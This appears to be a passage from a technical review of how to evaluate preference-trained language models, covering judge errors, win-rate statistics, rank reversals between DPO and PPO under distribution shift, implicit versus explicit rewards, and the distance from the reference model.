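No method has trained against a held-out reward model. If PPO's own reward model did the scoring, PPO would have an advantage. Reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.29% after researchers translated the prompts, and to 65.69% after they replaced some words in the answers with random ones. A researcher can run a similar check before using a reward model to score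 answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) paraphrased the answers in a test set, translated them into French and Spanish, and compared accuracy on each version.

Safety classifiers label answers as harmful or harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked these labels against human ones and found that the classifiers' accuracy varied with the answering model and the kind of harm, and was often close to chance. Even a perfect classifier would measure only harm, so a model that gave a harmless but irrelevant answer to every request would score 100%.

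Scoring by exact match with a known answer suits school mathematics but not open-ended advice. It can also mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. For example, a model trained on forum posts might write "a dozen" when the reference answer is "12". *JudgeSense* (2026) cites researchers who blame rigid answer matching for much of language models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording.

### The same forum under two judges

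The judge in the human study had only one question to answer, which response was more helpful. An engineer's reply to a cooking question can pass that test. Karouzos and colleagues therefore scored the AskCulinary models again with a domain-aware prompt, which casts the judge as a culinary critic and asks for ordinary kitchen terms instead of engineering or scientific jargon. These are the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

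| Data for the SFT stage | SFT, standard judge | DPO, standard judge | SFT, domain-aware | DPO, domain-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskEngineers | 60.08 | 61.45 | 57.06 | 57.62 |
| Both forums | 60.68 | 58.80 | 60.24 | 60.94 |
| AskCulinary | 64.94 | 64.69 | 61.45 | 61.92 |
| AskCulinary, pseudo-labelled | 76.04 | 75.52 | 77.60 | 79.00 |

DPO used preferences from AskEngineers in the first three rows and pseudo-labelled preferences in the last. With the domain-aware judge, source-only DPO scored 3.83 points lower and pseudo-labelled DPO scored 3.48 points higher, so the lead of pseudo-labelled DPO grew from 14 points to 21. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the small generalisation gaps on these forums partly reflect an insensitive judge, and that pseudo-labelling did adapt the model to cooking.

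The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second is less secure. The prompt lists engineering jargon as a fault, so models trained on AskEngineers were always likely to lose points. A bigger problem is that the SFT model trained on real AskCulinary answers lost 3.49 points, almost as many as source-only DPO. The judge's standard for a professional cook apparently differs from how people on the forum write. The human study didn't test the domain-aware prompt.

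In each of the lower three rows, SFT scores higher than DPO under the standard judge but lower under the domain-aware one. The differences are all under two points, so they might be noise. But a researcher who looked only at the rankings would reach opposite conclusions about whether to run DPO, depending on the judge.

### Equal and unequal judge errors

A judge can make many mistakes and still rank two methods correctly. Let $\theta$ be a method's true win rate, the one that careful human raters would give it. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of true wins that it counts as wins, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of true losses that it counts as losses. The measured win rate is then, on average,

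$$p = (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0).$$

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use this relation to explain why raw scores are too high for poor models and too low for good ones. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the same for both methods, the measured lead is the true lead multiplied by $q_0+q_1-1$. The lead shrinks, but the order stays the same as long as the judge is better than chance.

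The ranking can change if the judge is less accurate for one method than for the other. In the invented scores below, method A's true score is 60% and method B's is 56%.

| Judge's accuracy | A, measured | B, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 for both | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| Specificity only 0.80 for B | 56.0% | 59.2% |

In the second row, the judge scores a fifth of B's losses as wins, perhaps because B's answers are confident and neatly formatted. If this happens only on the target prompts, the result looks exactly like a rank reversal. Adding more prompts won't help, because it reduces random variation but not systematic distortion (*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, 2026).

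Human labels can. Solving the equation for the true win rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1},$$

and a researcher can estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a sample that both people and the judge have scored. Lee and colleagues show that this correction stays unbiased when the sample comes from a different distribution than the test. That holds if only the share of good answers changes, since the formula still needs the judge's error rates to be the same in both places. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that error rates can depend on the material being judged, so in general they don't carry over from one system to another. The legal benchmark, where the judge did worse on model-written answers, suggests that the warning applies here.

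The safe course is to label some target answers from every method. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 labels to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. That is precise enough to detect a badly biased judge, but not to tell whether a two-point lead is real.

### Gap, gain and order

Janiak and colleagues interpret a smaller generalisation gap as greater robustness. This works for methods with similar source scores, but otherwise a method can look robust because its source score is low. After Karouzos and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on both Reddit and news summaries, it won 41.5% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 40.4% on news, a gap of 1.1 points. DPO on the Reddit judgments raised these win rates to 87.8% and 66.9%. The DPO model is the better choice for summarising news, even though its gap is 20.9 points.

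A gap can also shrink because training lowers the source score. In the same study, PPO with Llama-3.1-8B did better on news than on Reddit posts, partly because it had lowered the Reddit score to 15 points below the SFT model's.

A more useful report gives the source score, the target score and the gain over the SFT model together. The scores here are invented:

| Model | Source | Target | Gap | Gain over SFT, source | Gain over SFT, target |
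|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52 | 45 | 7 | | |
| A | 74 | 58 | 16 | +22 | +13 |
| B | 70 | 61 | 9 | +18 | +16 |
| C | 63 | 55 | 8 | +11 | +10 |
| D | 54 | 48 | 6 | +2 | +3 |

D's training hardly changed the SFT model, so D has the smallest gap but also the worst scores of the four methods, both in and out of distribution. B is the best choice for the target distribution, where it kept most of its improvement, while A lost nearly half.

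Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. For every pair of methods, check whether the same one is ahead on both datasets. If so, the pair is concordant, and if the order flips, it is discordant. With $m$ methods and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{m(m-1)/2}.$$

$\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite rankings. The four methods form six pairs, and only A and B swap order between the two rankings, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

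Four methods are too few to tell whether this fairly high tau reflects real agreement. Of the 24 possible orders, four give a tau of at least 0.67, so chance alone would produce such a value one time in six. Tau also ignores which pair changed places. If C and D had swapped instead, tau would still be 0.67, but both rankings would have the same best method.

The same formula can compare two judges. The eight AskCulinary models form 28 pairs, and the standard and domain-aware judges rank six of them in opposite order, which gives a tau of 0.57. This difference came from changing only the judge's instructions, with the same models and forum.

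### How many prompts it takes

A different sample of prompts would have given a slightly different win rate. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. A win rate of 58% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 1.6 points and an interval from 55% to 61%.

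Related prompts carry less information than this formula assumes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times the naive one. Several questions from one forum thread, or one question in five languages, cause the same problem. Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating each group of related prompts as a unit.

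On Karouzos and colleagues' news data, PPO with Llama-3.1-8B won 59.7% of comparisons and source-only DPO won 58.1%, although DPO was far ahead on Reddit posts. DPO therefore lost its lead on news, but the ranking reversed only if PPO's 1.6-point lead is real.

Researchers commonly plan for 5% significance and 80% power. This means a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding one of the stated size. If each model answers its own separate set of prompts, the number needed per model is

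$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A-p_B)^2} \approx 7.85\times\frac{0.484}{0.016^2} \approx 14{,}800.$$

The difference appears squared in the denominator, so a lead half as large needs four times as many prompts.

Pairing brings the number down. When both models answer the same prompts, a prompt on which both win or both lose doesn't affect the difference between them. Only the share $d$ of prompts on which exactly one model wins contributes noise:

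$$n = 7.85\times\frac{d-(p_A-p_B)^2}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

If the two models' wins were unrelated, $d$ would be 48% and pairing would not reduce the 14,800 prompts needed. At $d = 24\%$ the test needs about 7,400 prompts, and at 10% about 3,100. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of a single model's score. Here, that would mean roughly 7,400 prompts. Win rates against a reference answer may behave differently from the benchmark scores Wang studied, so $d$ is worth measuring in a small pilot.

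Models also give different answers to the same prompt each time. Wang found that in a paired comparison this variation is typically larger than the variation between prompts, so averaging several answers per prompt makes much smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was 11 points for an unpaired comparison, 8 for a paired one, and between 2 and 4 for a paired one with averaging.

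Many test sets are too small to reliably detect the leads that researchers report. With one answer per prompt and win rates near 60%, the smallest difference that AlpacaEval's 805 prompts can reliably detect is about 7 points in an unpaired comparison, or 5 points if pairing halves the variance.

The paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a lead without a formula:

1. Draw $n$ prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats.
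2. For each prompt drawn, keep the scores of both methods together.
3. Compute A's lead on this sample.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the leads.

Wang used a bootstrap to compare two training runs on 500 software tasks. The unpaired version showed no meaningful difference, but in the paired version the better run led by 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, because a formula is enough, but accepts it for more complicated statistics. Kendall's tau is one of these. To support a rank reversal, the interval for A's lead should lie entirely above zero on the source and entirely below zero on the target.

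Comparing many methods produces false alarms. Six methods form 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, 15 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one "significant" difference more than half the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 15, the next with 5% divided by 14, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With four methods and six pairs, Bonferroni raises the number of prompts needed for the paired comparison in the PPO and DPO example from 7,400 to about 11,400. A researcher who names a single comparison in advance does not need this correction. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles paired and clustered comparisons of many models.

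*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends reporting a set of possible ranks for each system instead of a single order. If the test can't separate A from B but puts both clearly above the rest, the possible ranks for both A and B are 1 and 2.

All these calculations treat the judge and the trained models as fixed. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt made standard errors 53–70% too small in tests on safety and ideology. Retraining a model with a new random seed can also change its scores.

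### Ranking recorded answers

Measuring a win rate takes a lot of work because every model has to write new answers and a judge has to read them. Measuring ranking accuracy takes less. It is the share of recorded answer pairs for which the model gives the better answer a higher probability than the worse one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that well-known preference-trained models had a ranking accuracy below 60% on most common datasets. The starting model had a large influence. When they trained the small model Pythia 2.8B with DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly by the time it reached its best validation loss.

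They also tracked ranking accuracy and win rate during training. Both rose at first, while the model was close to its reference, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. A variant of DPO with an adjustable pull towards the reference model showed the same pattern. Both experiments used a single small model and prompts from the training data, so the point at which the two measures diverge could differ for other models.

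The two rankings can differ because ranking accuracy is measured on recorded answers that the trained model didn't write. While the trained model stays close to the reference model, it still writes answers much like the recorded ones. Once it has moved far away, it may almost never write either answer in a pair, so how it ranks them has little bearing on what a user sees.

Researchers often use a related measure for DPO, which counts a pair as correct if the implicit reward is higher for the better answer. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that this accuracy reaches its maximum as the DPO loss approaches its lowest possible value. But they caution that this doesn't show that the model generates better answers, because both answers in a pair can become less likely. Suppose, with unrealistically large numbers, that training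 lowers the probability of the better answer from 1% to 0.2% and that of the worse answer from 0.8% to 0.01%. The better answer is now 20 times as likely as the worse one, up from 1.25 times, so the pair counts as correct. But the model has shifted 1.59 percentage points of probability to other answers, which may be worse than both.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, reach a similar conclusion from two requirements. A score should be higher when people prefer the answer, and it should weight answers by how often the model writes them. They prove that only a win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both requirements, while ranking accuracy fails the second.

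Ranking accuracy is still useful during training, when frequent win-rate tests would be too expensive. *AMaPO* (2025), which introduces another preference optimiser, uses it this way and describes it as a predictor of later performance only within a certain range of KL divergence. That condition is a serious problem for comparing optimisers, because one method may stay within the range while another leaves it. Two models with equal ranking accuracy could then have very different win rates. A model may also be within the range on source prompts but outside it on target prompts.

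## Why a change of prompts can change the ranking

In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, DPO was far ahead of PPO on Reddit posts and about level with it on news articles. Under ideal conditions, the two methods produce the same final model if they start from the same SFT model and learn from the same judgments, so neither could outrank the other on any prompt. The difference in their results must therefore come from the ways real training departs from those conditions.

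### The optimum that DPO and PPO share

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The KL-penalised objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Because $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The values in the denominator don't add up to one, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, gives

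$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Now suppose that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward $r^*$, and that the dataset contains unlimited judgments of every pair of answers. The reward model's loss is lowest when its reward differences equal the true ones, and perfect reinforcement learning on that reward leads to $\pi^*$. DPO minimises the same loss with the implicit reward $s$ in place of $r$, so $s(y)=r^*(y)+c$ for some constant $c$. By the definition of $s$,

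$$\pi_\theta(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r^*(y)/\beta}\,e^{c/\beta}.$$

The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes $c$ and makes $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi^*$.

Rafailov and colleagues state one condition explicitly, that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. The network must also be able to represent $\pi^*$, and training must find it. Because the argument applies to each prompt separately, the training prompts must also cover the target prompts. A network with unlimited capacity, trained only on cooking questions, could match $\pi^*$ on all of them and still behave arbitrarily on questions about pumps.

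ORPO and SimPO have no reference model, and KTO doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model, so this argument doesn't apply to them. They could differ from DPO even with perfect data. A difference between DPO and PPO must come from finite data, missing prompts or answers, the form of the reward, or imperfect optimisation.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the better answer in the training data without being what makes it better. Suppose that the longer answer wins 80% of source pairs but only 40% of target pairs, perhaps because the target users read on their phones. A content cue, such as whether the answer includes a necessary warning, identifies the better answer in 70% of pairs on both sides. One method learns to rank by length and another by content:

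| Method ranks by | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Content | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The first method leads by 10 points on the source and trails by 30 on the target. If longer answers won 75% of target pairs, it would still lead there by 5 points. The order reverses when longer answers win less than 70% of target pairs.

A real method can use both cues. If the cues make their errors independently, the reward that best fits the source adds $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ for the longer answer and $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$ for the one with the better content. Length outweighs content whenever the two conflict, so this reward ranks every pair as the length rule does and scores 80% on the source and 40% on the target. A method that gave content the same weight but length only 0.8 would follow content in every conflict and score 70% on both. With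 dozens of weaker cues, the switch from length to content would be more gradual, but a method can still score lower on the target because it fitted the source better.

Answer length affects published scores. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two rounds of DPO on its own answers. This made its answers 29% longer and raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 24.5% to 50.6%. When corrected for length, the win rate rose from 24.6% to 44.5%, a gain about a quarter smaller. One round of DPO on a fixed dataset made the answers 17% shorter. The raw win rate fell to 22.9% but the corrected one rose to 27.7%, so this training improved the score only after the correction.

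These numbers don't show whether the model learned length as a cue or the judge favoured long answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. With a simple prompt, it preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 47% of comparisons. When the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, the figure was 54%, closer to the 58% among human raters.

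### Implicit and explicit rewards

PPO usually learns from an explicit reward model, a language model with an extra layer that outputs a score, while DPO has only its implicit reward. If the implicit reward ranks unfamiliar answers less accurately than the explicit model does, DPO's performance might drop more than PPO's when the prompts change.

Lin and colleagues tested this in 2024 with their three training datasets and five unfamiliar test sets for each. In-distribution, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, which is practically a tie. Out of distribution it was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit reward trailed by 3% on average and by 7% at worst. Four of their nine combinations of model and training data show how the order could change (HH is HH-RLHF, and Arena is the Chatbot Arena votes):

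| Model and training data | Implicit, source | Explicit, source | Implicit, OOD average | Explicit, OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, HH | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Gemma-2B, UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-7B, HH | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |

The accuracy ranking reverses in the first two rows. With Gemma-7B, both leads are more than three times their standard error across random seeds, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of that error. The explicit reward had the higher OOD average in all nine combinations.

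The implicit reward also did worse in Lin and colleagues' separate tests of prompt shift and response shift, both with Gemma-2B. It can therefore do worse even when the prompts don't change.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* traces the deficit to wording. Let $h(y)$ be the hidden representation of an answer, the list of numbers that the network computes from the text before producing any output. If only the final layer learns, one training step on a pair changes the explicit reward of another answer $\bar y$ in proportion to

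$$\big\langle h(\bar y),\ h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big\rangle.$$

A paraphrase of the better answer usually has a similar representation, so its reward rises too. The corresponding formula for the implicit reward has an extra factor for every pair of tokens in the two answers. This factor is positive when the tokens are identical and tends to be negative when they are different words that could fill the same place. In the cream-sauce record, training on "the cream may separate" makes "separate" more likely after "may", partly by making "split" less likely. An answer that gives the same warning in other words can therefore lose implicit reward.

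In one small experiment, researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, trained both kinds of reward on them, and tested the rewards on paraphrases. The explicit reward ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit reward ranked every pair correctly in the original wording but about 2% of the paraphrased pairs, far worse than guessing. With only eight training answers, a shortcut based on wording is unusually easy to learn, and larger datasets gave less extreme results.

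For those larger tests, the researchers trained six instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
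| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Another mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The deficit doesn't hold for every kind of shift. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward led the implicit reward by 10.6 points on the source but trailed it by 9.9 on mathematics and code. This reversal is in the opposite direction from the one Lin and colleagues found. The wording mechanism explains why the explicit reward should lose its advantage when everything about the task changes, but not why the implicit reward should then win. The researchers leave that question open.

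The advantage on mathematics and code may also be fragile. Lin and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, and tested it on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which consists of mathematics and code. The explicit reward scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%. The two studies' results differ even on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where Lin and colleagues found the implicit reward less than 4 points behind. The differences could arise because they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs separately for each kind of reward, or because they used partly different models.

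An older explanation was that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must also generate good answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tests this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The model behind the implicit reward could not generate a single correct route, yet the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward.

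Lin and colleagues tested a shift in prompts from Reddit posts to news and found that the implicit reward did worse. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated written summaries under the same kind of shift and found that DPO still beat PPO on news, by a wider margin than on Reddit. The two studies used different models, but the comparison suggests that the accuracy of models' rewards shouldn't be used to predict how the trained models will rank.

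### Answers missing from the data

DPO's loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate the danger with three possible answers. The reference model writes the first two half the time each and never writes the third. The dataset contains one judgment, that the first is better than the second. If the trained model gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

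$$\log\!\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big),$$

which reaches its minimum whenever $b=0$. A model that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time is therefore as good as any other by this loss. PPO can't arrive there, because its KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never writes. Xu and colleagues prove that every solution PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but not the other way round.

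Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that this example needs a rater who never wavers, which under the Bradley–Terry model means an infinite reward difference. They construct a failure that doesn't. In the version below, with invented numbers and $\beta=1$, raters prefer the first answer to the second 70% of the time:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
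|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shared optimum | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Another model with the same DPO loss | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The last model has lowered the first two probabilities by the same factor. Their ratio hasn't changed, so the DPO loss hasn't either, but a tenth of its answers are now of a kind that no rater has judged.

Actual language models give every answer some probability, so what matters is the coverage, measured by the largest ratio

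$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If the reference model writes an answer once in a million times and the trained model writes it once in ten, $C$ is at least 100,000. Song and colleagues prove that a method's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the reward on the reference model's answers. DPO needs the bound $C$ to hold for every possible model (global coverage), while reinforcement learning needs it only for models close to the reference, because the penalty keeps the trained model close. If the learned reward always lies between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference model can raise the average reward by at most $2R$, so the optimal model's KL divergence from the reference can't exceed $2R/\beta$.

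A model can stay within the KL limit and still have an enormous $C$, so a smaller KL divergence isn't complete protection. The construction also proves only that a bad model can have a good DPO loss. Training may never reach such a model, because it starts from the reference model and changes weights that all answers share.

In small simulations, preference optimisation sometimes handles answers missing from the data badly and sometimes handles them well. Xu and colleagues trained simple networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each. For one answer missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also overrated missing answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting the error. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers described by 16 shared features and included judgments on only half of the answers. DPO and reinforcement learning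 both correctly raised the probability of the best answer, which was in the unjudged half. When the answers shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of unjudged answers regardless of their quality. Missing answers are therefore less of a problem when what the model learns from the judged answers carries over to them.

The proofs don't show that DPO is necessarily riskier than PPO on unfamiliar prompts. PPO samples answers only to its training prompts, so neither method is corrected on the target prompts, and what PPO learns about which answers to avoid has to generalise to them, just as the preferences DPO learns do.

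### Whose answers to train on

One remedy for missing answers is to train with on-policy data, meaning answers from the model being trained. Off-policy data comes from other models, people or an older version of the model. DPO can use either, as long as someone or something judges the new answers.

On SafeRLHF, Xu and colleagues found that DPO from an SFT model trained on general instructions produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. This rose to 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from the dataset, which brought it closer to the recorded answers. After two rounds of training on fresh answers, DPO reached 99.7%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, but its answers remained much less helpful than PPO's.

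It is hard to attribute the benefit to fresh answers alone, because an explicit reward model scored them, so the experiment changed both the answers and the reward. In another run, Xu and colleagues discarded pairs of answers with the same safety label, and DPO reached 95.8% without any new answers. Noisy judgments may have caused much of the original problem.

Sun and colleagues kept the judge constant. They gave UltraFeedback prompts to three models and had one ranking model, PairRM, judge both the recorded answers and the models' own. These are the changes in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of DPO:

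| Starting model | Win rate before | Change with recorded answers | Change with own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59 | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 8.12 | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.81 | +0.16 | −1.60 |

On-policy data, meaning the model's own answers, was three times as effective as recorded answers for Llama-3 but less than half as effective for Zephyr. Phi-2's changes are small enough to be noise. After one round of training on recorded answers, Zephyr improved more with on-policy data. A second round gained 12.51 points with its own answers and 3.00 with the recorded ones.

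Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model goes through two stages. It first needs diverse answers to learn what raters like, and later needs high-quality answers to refine that knowledge. This fits the coverage argument, because a weak model's own answers may include few good ones to learn from. But assigning each model to a stage according to which data helped it only restates the result, so Sun and colleagues also propose a test for the stage. It estimates whether the recorded answers or the model's own are closer to the text that the judge's preferences imply.

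The starting model matters when comparing optimisers. An online method might beat an offline one when both start from Llama-3 but lose when both start from Zephyr, even on the same prompts. The ranking on new prompts could also depend on the starting model, if its own answers are good on the source prompts but poor on the target prompts.

### Prompts without judgments

Once a reward model exists, online methods such as PPO can also train on prompts whose responses nobody has judged, while ordinary DPO needs a judged pair of responses for every prompt. Xu and colleagues cite this as a reason for PPO's advantage over DPO. If the extra prompts resemble the target prompts, they could supply some of the missing coverage.

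Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyse how much additional prompts can help in an idealised setting. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that training has access to the true reward. If answers to the prompts vary in every feature, a large enough set of prompts determines the weights exactly, but Li and colleagues concede that prompts are rarely that diverse. Under a weaker condition, in which the uncovered features matter less as the dataset grows, the bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. The bound applies to new prompts from the same distribution, so more training prompts about cooking, for example, might do little for performance on questions about pumps.

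In practice the true reward isn't available, and the benefit depends on how well the learned reward scores answers to the new prompts. Lin and colleagues continued training a Gemma-2B DPO model on new prompts that had no preference labels. In each round, the model wrote eight answers per prompt and was trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.09% to 13.86% after two rounds when an explicit reward scored the answers, but only to 11.13% with the implicit reward. The difference between the two rewards might be noise at these sample sizes. The experiment also has no run with fresh answers to the old prompts, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the new prompts and how much from on-policy data.

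Rafailov and colleagues trained PPO on additional unlabelled Reddit prompts that DPO never used, but DPO still outperformed PPO on news articles. This weakens the general claim that extra prompts make PPO more robust. However, the extra prompts came from Reddit, the source distribution, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from unlabelled news articles.

Training on target prompts also carries a risk when the reward is inaccurate on them. In the UltraFeedback experiment above, the explicit reward ranked only 62.1% of mathematics and code pairs correctly, so PPO with that reward could get worse on the target while its measured reward rises.

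### Distance from the reference model

At the shared optimum, a small reward error can also cause a large change in behaviour. If the learned reward overrates one answer relative to another by $e$, the optimal model's odds of writing it rather than the other are too high by a factor of $\exp(e/\beta)$. For an error of 0.5, that factor is 2.7 at $\beta=0.5$ and 148 at $\beta=0.1$. On source prompts, where the reward is fairly accurate, a weak penalty (small $\beta$) mostly increases the gains, but on target prompts it increases the errors too. A method that has moved far from the reference model could therefore outperform other methods on source prompts but do worse than them on target prompts.

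Song and colleagues tested whether staying close to the reference model helps, using a hybrid method called HyPO. It keeps the DPO loss on recorded preference pairs and adds a KL penalty on newly sampled answers, which need no preference labels. On Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO lowered the KL divergence from DPO's 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. With Pythia-1.4B, the divergence fell from 45 to 27 and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, though this rise in win rate is only about two standard errors. HyPO's win rate was still below PPO's, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separately learned reward may generalise better.

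Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its average score on MT-Bench, a public chat benchmark, from 8.10 to 7.75, while training it with HyPO left the score at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, another public chat benchmark, both methods improved the model, and HyPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO. This is some evidence that controlling the distance from the reference model helps on other prompts, but without scores on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, we can't tell whether HyPO reduced the generalisation gap.

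DPO doesn't always move further from the reference model than PPO for the same gain in reward. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, a task with a known reward, and tried several penalty strengths for each method. At every KL divergence, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Moving further from the SFT model can also help. Xu and colleagues slowly updated PPO's reference model to follow the model being trained, because a fixed reference could hold that model too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. The share of interview-level programming problems the trained model solved within five attempts rose from 14.6% to 18.0%.

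A fair comparison would therefore run each method at several penalty strengths and compare the models at equal KL divergence. If the rank reversal disappears, the cause was probably penalty strength rather than the choice of method. The divergence also needs to be measured on target prompts, because the training penalty averages only over source prompts, so a model that stays close to its reference on Reddit posts may be far from it on news.

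## Results on summaries, questions and general instructions

The paper that introduced DPO included a small out-of-distribution test. Rafailov and colleagues took a GPT-J model fine-tuned to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset). They trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO, and asked GPT-4 whether each model's summaries were better than the human ones. Then they gave both models news articles from CNN/DailyMail and changed only "forum post" to "news article" in GPT-4's instructions.

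| | Reddit posts, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | about 61% | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% | 23% |

Temperature sets how randomly a model picks its words. At 0 it always takes the most likely one.

DPO's lead over PPO grew from 4 points on Reddit to 10 on news, because PPO's score fell more than DPO's. By the formula for unpaired comparisons, reliably detecting the news lead takes about 330 prompts per model, while the Reddit lead takes about 2,400.

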